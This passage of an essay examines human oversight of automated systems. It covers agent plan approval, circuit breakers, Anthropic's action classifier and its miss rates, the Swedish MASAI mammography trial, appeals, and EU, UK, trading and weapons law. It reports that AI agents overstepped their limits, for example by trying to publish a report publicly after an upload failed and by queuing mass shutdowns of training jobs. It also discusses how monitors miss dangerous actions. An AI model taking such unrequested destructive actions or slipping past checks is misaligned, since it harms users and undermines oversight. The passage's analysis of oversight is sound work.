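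A person can also approve an agent's plan for a whole task instead of its separate steps. The agent describes what it intends to do, and the user decides whether the plan makes sense and whether it goes too far. The 39 per cent rejection rate for plans suggests that people do engage with this question, and they may also be better able to judge a plan than separate steps. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning separate versions of the code. The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. A request to approve that command would have looked like part of the job, but a plan listing the branches and their locations could have revealed the misunderstanding.

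Reviewing an agent's plan can miss risky actions because the agent writes the plan before it runs into difficulties. Inside Anthropic, an agent once failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. A reviewer would have approved a plan to upload the report to the drive. A classifier running during the work blocked the public upload.

### Automatic stops

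Anthropic's coding agent has a circuit breaker that counts the actions a classifier blocks. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the software stops the agent and asks the user to take over. If no user is present, it ends the session.

The two thresholds detect different things. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless ones. If such errors were independent, the chance of it blocking any given three harmless actions in a row would be about one in 16 million. Three blocks in a row therefore suggest a persistent problem, although the agent may be retrying a harmless action that the classifier misjudges each time. Twenty blocks can build up by chance in a very long session, because the classifier would wrongly block about 20 of every 5,000 harmless actions.

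A rate limit caps how much a system can do in a given time. In another incident at Anthropic, an agent tried to shut down processes on about 2,000 groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. The classifier stopped this too. Even without the classifier, a limit of 20 shutdowns an hour would have contained most of the damage without anyone having to judge whether the shutdowns made sense, just as an exchange can halt trading without knowing why prices are crashing. The same limit would not stop an agent from deleting a single database that held all the company's customer records.

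People choose in advance what an automatic stop counts and what threshold triggers it, as with a reactor trip. The stop fails if the harm doesn't change the count.

### Watching and interrupting

Some users let an agent run without approvals but watch it and step in when necessary. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows that this becomes more common with experience. New users of its coding agent approved all actions automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Yet the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5 per cent for new users.

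Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but have moved from approving each action (in the loop) to intervening when something needs correcting (on the loop). The data fit this account, but approval settings may explain part of the rise in interruptions. Users who have to approve every action can stop a bad one by rejecting it, which doesn't count as an interruption, while users who have turned off approval requests can stop the agent only by interrupting it.

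Users interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction in 32 per cent of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 per cent. Some of the corrections may have prevented harm, but the figures don't show how many harmful actions users missed. When other companies' agents acted through Anthropic's models, people had some involvement in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on the most complex.

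Watching becomes less effective as turns get longer. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, short enough for a user to watch easily. By January 2026, the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes. Few people will watch a screen closely for that long, and Mackworth's experiments suggest that those who try will do it poorly.

The agent can also stop to ask a question. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. These questions direct people's attention to some of the places where the agent needs help. But as with Waymo's cars, they can't help when the software makes a mistake without detecting any uncertainty.

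Agents can also ask people too many questions. According to *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), 80 per cent of the delays in sessions at Anthropic came from agents waiting for a person. Hochstein quotes an engineer who compared the agents to children who ask for help with the same urgency whether they need a juice box opened or are bleeding. In response, some of the engineers set up an agent to sort the other agents' requests, or had one agent review another's work.

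### Automated checkers

An automated checker examines every case and either blocks the doubtful ones or passes them to a person. Anthropic's version first applies fixed rules that let the agent read files freely and edit files in the project folder, because programmers can compare the old and new versions later. Other actions, such as running commands or fetching web pages, go to a classifier.

The classifier works in two stages. A quick first check is set to block anything suspicious, and it flagged 8.5 per cent of harmless actions. A slower second check re-examines the flagged actions, which reduces false alarms to 0.4 per cent. But the second check also releases some actions that were rightly flagged, which raised the share of missed actions among the 52 real examples from 6.6 to 17 per cent.

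Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on how much damage the missed actions do and on whether people would properly read 850 requests. The designers made this choice once for all users, whereas a user who approves commands by hand makes a smaller version of it for each command.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so that a persuasive but wrong one couldn't influence the verdict. Like Bainbridge's directly wired displays, the check therefore depends less on the system it checks.

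In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified an action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed change to the code, hasn't given the agent permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Deciding whether somebody has consented to a particular risk requires judging what they meant, and nobody has written an exact specification for that.

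Even an imperfect checker may do better than tired people. It blocked far more of the planted commands than Anthropic's 1,053 testers did. In real sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety systems had already flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automatic mode. But users chose their own mode, so those who approved by hand may have been doing riskier work. Another limitation is that an AI model graded the harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

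The checker missed 11 per cent of the planted commands and 17 per cent of the real examples. After improvements, it missed 7 per cent of the artificial attacks that Apollo Research, a British safety company, had designed to find its weaknesses. Each figure applies to a particular set of cases and version of the software, so an organisation can't assume that any of them will hold everywhere.

The checker may also fail on the same cases as the agent. Both run on Anthropic's models, and Reid and colleagues warn that AI agents built on the same model can share blind spots. If two checkers each missed 17 per cent of dangerous actions, both would miss only about 3 per cent if their errors were independent, but the full 17 per cent if they shared all their blind spots. An organisation can't tell from the two miss rates how much the blind spots overlap. It has to run both checkers on the same cases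 and count how often they fail together.

Bainbridge asked how anyone would know that a monitoring computer is working. The same question applies to a classifier, because a lack of alarms may mean either that nothing is wrong or that the classifier is missing dangerous actions. One way to check is to regularly give it simulated dangerous actions and count how many it catches, but this tests only for dangers that somebody has thought of.

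People can also read some of the actions the classifier allowed, which could turn up a danger nobody expected. But if one action in 1,000 is dangerous and the classifier misses 17 per cent of those, only about one in 5,900 allowed actions is dangerous. Someone would have to read more than 17,000 of them to have a good chance of finding one.

### Sorting mammograms in Sweden

The best evidence for letting a machine direct people's attention comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial. Doctors using AI found more cancers and spent 44 per cent less effort on reading. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also marked suspicious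 areas.

The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* notes that about 90 per cent of the examinations went to a single reader. The average mammogram therefore needed 1.1 readings instead of 2, a reduction of 45 per cent, which almost exactly matches the trial's reported figure. The size of the reduction depended on the threshold for using two readers. If each score covered a tenth of the mammograms and the clinics had sent the top two scores to two readers, the reduction would have been 40 per cent. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* treats the reduction in workload as a setting that the operator chooses, not a property of the technology.

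The final results appeared in January 2026. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that screening detected 80.5 per cent of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8 per cent in the other. In both groups, doctors correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of the women without cancer, so the higher detection rate did not come from calling back more healthy women.

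The trial's main measure was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years if no further screening is due. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported 12 per cent fewer with AI, 82 compared with 93. This difference could easily be due to chance, because the results are compatible with anything from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. The researchers set out to show that sorting by AI wouldn't raise the rate by more than 20 per cent, and they succeeded.

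Based on the percentages, doctors found about 338 cancers at screening in the AI group and 262 in the other, a difference of 76, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared later in the AI group. Some of the additional cancers may have been growing so slowly that they would have caused symptoms only after the follow-up ended, or never. Early detection could still have helped many of these women, since most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes. It will take longer than two years to find out whether it did.

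Programmes elsewhere have had similar results, though not in randomised trials. In Denmark, cancers found per 1,000 screenings rose from 7.0 to 8.2 with AI, while false alarms and reading workload fell by about a third. In a German study of 463,094 women, doctors found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it.

In the MASAI trial, software decided how many doctors would read each mammogram, but at least one doctor read every mammogram. The trial is good evidence for using AI to decide where people should look hardest. Most automated checkers clear cases that no person looks at, and the trial doesn't show that this is safe.

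### Samples, audits and appeals

After a system has acted, people can check a random sample of its decisions and judge whether the error rate is acceptable. This works even for very large systems, though a sample may miss errors that are rare or affect only a small group.

An audit goes further and tries to find out how an error arose. With one agent, this mostly requires good records. Reid and colleagues point out that with several agents, the information may be spread across all of them, so no single record contains all of it. In the Sydney example, a log of the messages would show a correct request and a completed booking. Reid and colleagues recommend also recording what each agent inferred from a message, which would show when the booking agent assumed that the contractor was an executive.

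Audits of people work partly through deterrence. An accountant who knows that someone may check the books has a reason to keep them honestly. But as Reid and colleagues note, the threat of dismissal or legal liability doesn't apply to an AI agent. It can apply to the managers who deployed the agent, if the audit extends to them. Otherwise, an audit of an agent is useful only for the errors it finds and the corrections that follow.

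Appeals let the people affected choose which decisions are examined again. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users in the EU appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems in about two years. The platforms reversed 30 per cent of them, or nearly 50 million, far more than any sample could have found.

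The 30 per cent reversal rate applies only to appealed decisions and can't be extended to all moderation decisions, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case. At the pace that the EU's database recorded in 2026, platforms would make about 15 billion decisions in two years. The 165 million appealed decisions are roughly 1 per cent of that total, and the reversals are about 0.3 per cent. The true error rate could be close to 0.3 per cent or much higher, because nobody re-examined the decisions that users didn't appeal. Some users accepted them, while others may not have known how to appeal or may have thought a deleted comment wasn't worth the trouble.

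The platform also judges its own work in these appeals. In the first half of 2025, 99 per cent of moderation decisions enforced the platforms' own terms, not national or EU law, so a reversal usually means that a platform decided it had misapplied its own rule. Users can also take a dispute to an independent settlement body. In the same half-year, these bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of the closed cases. People who go to that trouble probably have unusually strong cases, and their disputes are very few compared with the millions of internal appeals.

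Appeals fail when people don't know there is something to appeal. Someone whose post is deleted will probably notice, but a job applicant whom a program ranks last may hear nothing and assume that other candidates were better. Even a successful appeal can come too late, as when a platform restores a deleted announcement of a demonstration a week after the event.

### What people can undo

Oversight after the fact works best when people can undo what the system did. Most agent actions seem to meet this condition. Anthropic found that only 0.8 per cent of 998,481 sampled actions appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer. This figure is a rough estimate because one of Anthropic's models judged each action on its own, without knowing what happened next. For instance, copying a file is easy to undo unless the file was confidential and someone has already read the copy.

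Oversight systems could save people's attention by requiring approval only for irreversible actions. If an agent takes 500 actions in a session and 0.8 per cent are irreversible, a person would have four to review instead of 500, and could read all four properly. The method depends on identifying irreversible actions correctly, and some will be misclassified.

The average also hides large differences between uses. Nearly half of the actions in Anthropic's sample came from software engineering, where programmers routinely keep old versions of their work. An agent that handles medical treatment or bank transfers will take far more irreversible actions. Even in this sample, 0.8 per cent amounts to about 8,000 actions.

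### Control without a person in the loop

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for methods like these in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, general-purpose technologies that changed society a great deal but remained under human control. They argue that people can control a system without approving every decision it makes.

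Narayanan and Kapoor find many kinds of control between those extremes. People can audit a system before they use it and at intervals afterwards, and monitor it and step in only when needed. Safety engineers have long used circuit breakers, backup components and equipment that fails in a safe state. Security specialists give each program only the access it needs, and software designers make actions reversible. Engineers developed these methods for machines that nobody could supervise step by step, so Narayanan and Kapoor see no reason why AI should need something entirely different. They also expect organisations to adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous, and a growing share of human work to consist of controlling it.

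The experience of Anthropic's staff fits that last prediction. Wilmers and colleagues describe a shift towards "meta-work", such as monitoring agents and building tools to keep track of them. Hochstein reports that meta-work takes up the largest share of time, 29 per cent, among the infrastructure staff. Hochstein sees this as an example of the central idea of cognitive systems engineering, a field that began in the early 1980s. The idea is that automation changes the kind of work people do and doesn't simply reduce the amount.

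Hochstein's view is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's, because a method can be decades old and still turn a reviewer's job into a different one. The table applies the three-part test to each method.

| Method | What the person examines | When | Evidence about a particular case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The range of allowed actions | Before any case arises | None |
| Testing | The system's results on chosen cases | Before use | None, only results from similar cases |
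| Plan approval | A whole task | Before it begins | The agent's description of its plan |
| Circuit breaker or rate limit | The threshold, and later the halted system | Before use and after a halt | A measured quantity |
| Watching and interrupting | Work in progress | After some steps have taken effect | The agent's displayed actions |
| Automated checker | Only the cases it passes on | Before those take effect | The person's own check for those, the checker's verdict for the rest |
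| MASAI | Every mammogram | Before the woman gets her result | The doctor's own reading, plus the AI's score and marks |
| Sampling and audit | Some past cases, and the records | Afterwards | The person's own check |
| Appeal | Cases that people complain about | Afterwards | The person's own check and the complaint |

Only MASAI keeps both the object and the timing of case-by-case review. It changed the evidence somewhat, because the AI's score replaced a second doctor's opinion for most women. Every other method changes at least one part of the test, and most change two or three, so by that standard the work is different in kind. But a reactor operator or a financial auditor of the 1970s would recognise most of the rows, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that people have made such changes before and kept control.

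Their argument is weaker where nobody knows what to measure. A rate limit needs something to count, and an audit needs a standard for calling a decision wrong. Anthropic's classifier could recognise a dangerous command, but no metric shows whether the user had consented to it. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that people in the loop do badly too, and the experiment with the 1,053 testers supports this. But unlike a threshold, a person who looks closely at a case can notice a problem nobody had listed in advance, as the Citigroup trader did when the risk screen showed a strange number. Samples and appeals restore some of this ability, because someone examines a real case with an open mind. An organisation that gives up case-by-case review therefore has good reason to keep reading some cases, even when all its metrics look normal.

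The other difficulty is irreversible harm. Auditing a missile strike may prevent later mistakes, but it can't help the people the strike killed. Permissions and tests still work here, and so does review by a person who has enough time to examine the individual case. Narayanan and Kapoor's own principles include restricting a system's access and keeping its actions reversible where possible. Human review slows the system down, so an organisation that wants to act irreversibly at machine speed has to trust its tests. For a system that identifies militants or predicts violence, there may be no reliable right answers to compare the test results with.

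All these methods also need people who know the work well enough to choose a sensible limit or recognise an error in a sample. Wilmers and colleagues found that junior positions now make up a smaller share of Anthropic's technical hiring, and that hiring managers increasingly look for judgement and the ability to work independently. Hochstein finds this unsurprising but depressing, because senior engineers start as junior ones.

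## What the law asks of human overseers

Lawmakers have often required that a person take part in decisions about people, such as those on loans and benefits. For trading systems, which are too fast for people to follow, they have required automatic limits and a way to stop the system. Some newer laws combine the two approaches but don't specify how much of a system's work a person must examine.

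### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that select job applicants or assess claims for benefits. The amended text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires the companies that provide these systems to design them for effective human oversight. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and "remain aware" of automation bias. They must also be able to reject or reverse its output in any particular situation, and to halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

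Most of these requirements can be met through either case-by-case review or system-level oversight. Watching for malfunctions concerns the system as a whole. The power to override applies to single outputs, but Article 14 doesn't generally require anyone to look at each one. Article 14 alone would allow a benefits office to let the system decide thousands of claims while staff who can reverse any of them look at only a few dozen. The power to reverse a decision doesn't help if nobody reviews the claim. Similarly, a stop button helps only if someone notices the problem in time to intervene.

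Article 14 requires case-by-case review for some biometric systems, such as those that compare faces in a crowd with a list of wanted people. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. They review only the matches, which limits the work. If a system scans 100,000 faces a day and reports 100 possible matches, staff have 200 checks to do. At five minutes each, that takes about 17 hours, a day's work for two or three people.

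If each reviewer wrongly confirms one false match in ten, and their errors are independent, both will confirm only one in 100. But they look at the same two photographs, so a stranger who closely resembles a wanted man may well fool them both. EU or national law can also waive the two-person check as disproportionate when the system is used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum. A wrong match in those areas can lead to an arrest, so the exception covers many of the cases in which a second check is most valuable.

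The requirement about automation bias is probably the weakest, because people who know about the bias still have it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can warn about the bias in the manual, but the employer decides how many cases a reviewer must get through in an hour. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, employers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and must normally keep the system's logs for at least six months. The article sets no maximum caseload or minimum time per case, although the logs could help an investigator work out how long reviewers spent.

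Compliance is also hard to verify. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that traditional compliance tests can't easily cover a requirement such as effective oversight. An inspector can press a stop button to see whether the system halts. But to find out whether reviewers accept too many wrong outputs, the inspector needs cases with known answers, and for many predictions there are none.

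Companies now have longer to work this out. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline for high-risk systems. Under the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act*, the high-risk rules, including Article 14, apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards were late. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management.

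### When a score already counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, treated this as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. People subject to such a decision can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Article 22 therefore requires human involvement in every decision with such effects by default, but under the exceptions a human need only review the decisions people contest.

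The word "solely" leaves an obvious loophole, since a company can put an employee at the end of an automated process and say that the employee decides. The court considered a version of this after a lender refused a loan to a woman in Germany, known as OQ, because of negative information from the credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined how it calculated scores, but it cited trade secrecy and wouldn't say which factors it had used or how it weighted them. It added that its customers made the actual decisions, but those customers generally didn't have the details they needed to explain a score either.

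Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, the decision is solely automated, and it significantly affects the person. Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that the doubtful point was whether a score counts as a decision. The court held that a score does count when it plays "a determining role" in whether the person gets credit. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the court reasoned, the scoring agency could escape the rules and nobody would have to explain the score.

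Under the judgment, the evidence behind a decision matters as well as who signs it. A bank employee who refuses a loan because of a score, and knows little else about the applicant, hasn't checked anything independently. But the share of low scores that end in refusal is an imperfect measure of how much lenders defer to the score. A loan officer who reads every file closely and refuses 97 of 100 applicants with low scores may be deferring to the score, or may have reached the same answer independently because the scores are good. To tell which, an investigator would need to know what the officer did when the score was wrong. The court didn't have to settle this, because the question it received was based on the assumption that lenders relied strongly on the score.

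EU lawmakers are now renegotiating Article 22. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objects that the Commission's proposed wording would move it away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. A compromise draft from April, described in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), keeps the prohibition but clarifies that, under the exception for contracts, an automated decision could count as necessary even if a person could have made it. That would make the exception much wider than the word "necessary" suggests, since a person could in principle make almost any lending decision. The member states agreed their position on 21 October, but the European Parliament still had none four days later (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*).

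The United Kingdom has gone further in its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. An employee who only confirms a score therefore shouldn't count as meaningful involvement. Similarly, the UK's data protection regulator has long said that reviewers must take an active part, weigh the recommendation against other information, and have the authority and competence to go against it.

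But the same Act makes the answer matter much less. Companies may now make most significant decisions entirely by machine, as long as they tell people, let them respond, and let them obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. The UK therefore requires case-by-case review less often, even though its law now defines that review more strictly.

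### Rules for trading firms and weapons

Trading law is written for markets where nobody can examine each order. A 2010 American rule requires brokers with market access to have automatic pre-trade limits, like the ones Knight Capital should have had. The broker must control these limits directly and review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule. A 2017 EU regulation requires similar limits, along with alerts within five seconds and the ability to cancel all of a firm's outstanding orders at once. After a strategy has run a preset number of times, the firm's software must disable it until a designated staff member turns it back on.

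These rules give people many tasks, all of them system-level oversight. Staff choose the limits, respond to alerts and decide when trading can resume. A regulator can test the controls by checking whether they reject an oversized order, which is much easier than testing whether someone remains aware of a bias.

The rules also hold firms responsible for inadequate controls. In 2013 the SEC fined Knight Capital $12 million in its first case under the American rule. British regulators fined Citigroup nearly £62 million over its 2022 accident, even though a trader had made the original mistake.

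The AI Act would be hard to write in the same way as trading rules. Trading rules can rely on numbers that measure much of the harm, but no such number shows when a hiring program wrongly rejects good applicants. Lawmakers may require human judgement in such cases because they can't specify a limit, but without such a number, people may struggle to judge them too.

The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons also requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't require a person to approve each target. It permits autonomous weapons, defined as weapons that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator once activated. People may exercise their judgement earlier, when they decide where, when and against what to use such a weapon.

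The directive's specific requirements are forms of system-level oversight. Developers must test the weapon under realistic conditions, and senior officials must normally review it before development and again before the military fields it. The weapon must also keep to the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further instructions. Some defences against attacks that leave little time to respond don't need the senior review. As the Patriot accidents showed, the decisions people make before such a system goes into use may matter more than anything its crew can do in a minute, though the exemption is understandable for a ship under missile fire.

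The wording of the Pentagon's definition is still in dispute. In July, Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued for an update on the grounds that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The dispute affects which systems need senior review, but it matters less for a system such as Maven, which recommends targets to a person. Software that leaves the choice to an officer falls outside the definition, however little time the officer has.

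### Requiring what people can't do

A law that requires people to do something they can't may do harm as well as fail. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, proposals, guidelines and other documents on how officials should oversee algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, as the GDPR does. Others emphasise that officials may depart from an algorithm's advice, or require officials' involvement to be meaningful. Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular result, so his criticism concerns case-by-case review.

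Green finds first that the vast majority of research suggests people can't reliably perform any of the oversight the policies require, and second that the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look legitimate. An agency with a dubious risk score can point out that an official makes the final decision, rather than defend the score on its merits. If the score causes harm, the agency and the score's vendor can blame the official.

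The evidence for the first finding is strong where officials judge predictions, as in most of Green's examples. The finding shouldn't be extended to all human review, since doctors in the Swedish screening trial worked well with AI, and a fraud reviewer can often find out whether a payment was fraudulent. The second finding is harder to establish because a survey of policies shows what governments require, but not how many agencies would have abandoned a bad algorithm if they couldn't have promised human oversight. Still, the incentive exists, because the word "solely" makes a human signature legally valuable whether or not the signer has checked anything.

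The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, reached similar conclusions. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) lists false assumptions behind many oversight arrangements. One is that a system will hand over to a person when it meets a case it can't handle. Software may have no way to do this, or may not detect that the case is unusual. Another is that a decision isn't automated if a person supervises it. Police in Durham, in northern England, for example, began using a program in 2017 that rated suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision but frequently followed the program's rating. When reviewers depend heavily on a system's recommendation, the EDPS wants organisations to treat the system as if it were acting alone.

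Overseers may also lack authority. In 2020, when the pandemic stopped school exams, England's exam regulator used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, the regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. This group was already looking at the whole system, so moving from reviewing single cases to system-level oversight doesn't help if overseers can't act on the problems they find.

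The EDPS calls oversight meaningful if it improves the system's decisions, and effective if it has a real, positive impact on outcomes. These are good standards because an organisation can fail them. A reviewer who makes the results worse, like the participants in the first part of the heart-sound experiment, would not count as a safeguard. But the paper concentrates on oversight while a system is running, on the grounds that a person can still step in before the output takes effect, and many of the fastest systems don't leave time for that.

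Green proposes that agencies should have to justify an algorithm before using it. An agency would explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision, and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works and that officials decide better with the algorithm than without it. The agency couldn't use an algorithm that violates fundamental rights or isn't trustworthy, even with a person in charge. It would then publish its justification, and could start using the algorithm only after public review and approval.

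Requiring the agency to publish its legal and statistical reasoning might have stopped Australia's Robodebt scheme. Government lawyers had warned about averaging income before the scheme began, but the public didn't know. Having to publish its reasoning would have made it much harder for the agency to ignore that advice.

The proposal has drawbacks. A trial of reviewers may not predict what they will do after a year in the job, so agencies would have to repeat it. Green's rule also puts the burden of proof on agencies that want to use an algorithm. If officials decide badly without one, their mistakes continue while the agency gathers evidence, and nobody has to justify them. That seems acceptable for a system that could repeat one error across hundreds of thousands of people, but less so for a small tool that an agency can easily withdraw.

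### Dignity, a hearing and someone to answer

Some arguments for keeping a person in each decision don't depend on whether people improve accuracy.

One objection appeals to dignity. SCHUFA assumes that someone will behave like other people with similar characteristics, so an applicant may lose a loan because of what strangers did. People often feel that this treats them as a data point, and Green cites research in which they found evaluation by an algorithm dehumanising. But a loan officer who distrusts young men with short employment histories also judges applicants by their similarity to others, and does so with less data. The objection is stronger when the decision requires moral judgement or attention to unusual circumstances. Green accepts that a general right to a human decision may be unwise, but thinks individual justice requires human judgement in cases like these.

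A hearing gives people a chance to say what the file leaves out. A tenant may have missed two months' rent because she was in hospital, and no program can take that into account if nobody recorded it. Even if she loses, she may reasonably care that someone considered her reasons. But a person doesn't have to be involved in every decision, because hearings can be held on request. An agency that decides 10,000 cases a week would need 125 full-time staff to give everyone a half-hour hearing, but only about six if 5 per cent of people asked for one. Under the GDPR's exceptions and the new UK rules, people have to ask, so those who don't understand the decision, or are too ill or busy to respond, will get no hearing.

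The argument from accountability is that somebody should have to give reasons for a decision and take responsibility for it. A program can't do that, and a large organisation may pass a complaint between departments until the applicant gives up. If a named official is responsible, the applicant at least has someone to ask.

However, that official may have had very little control over the result. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator similarly absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

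In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. The car's software had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Investigators also criticised Uber for weak safety procedures and for doing too little to keep its drivers from growing complacent. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Someone watching the road could probably have avoided the crash. But Uber had designed a job that consisted of watching a machine that nearly always works, and psychologists had known since the 1940s that people do this badly.

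Office reviewers can be in a similar position. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, argues that the AI Act requires someone who can override the system, but that the systems penalise that person. In her view, the model determines which corrections count as normal, and the user may have to start over. She offers no measurements. According to the EDPS, operators may also not dare to override a recommendation that could later prove correct. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, adds that overseers depend on the people around them. A reviewer who can ask a colleague for a second opinion, tell the developers about a recurring error and talk to the person affected can do much more than one who works alone. Banks suggests that AI may weaken these contacts if a confident score makes professionals less likely to ask anyone else.

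Elish's point is a reason to match blame to control, not to remove people. Trading law does this when it makes a chief executive certify a firm's limits. That kind of accountability doesn't require a person in each decision, but a hearing requires someone who can listen and change the result. If a benefits office gives its reviewers a risk score and twenty seconds per claim, the claimants haven't had a hearing, and the manager who set that time limit should answer for any wrong refusals.
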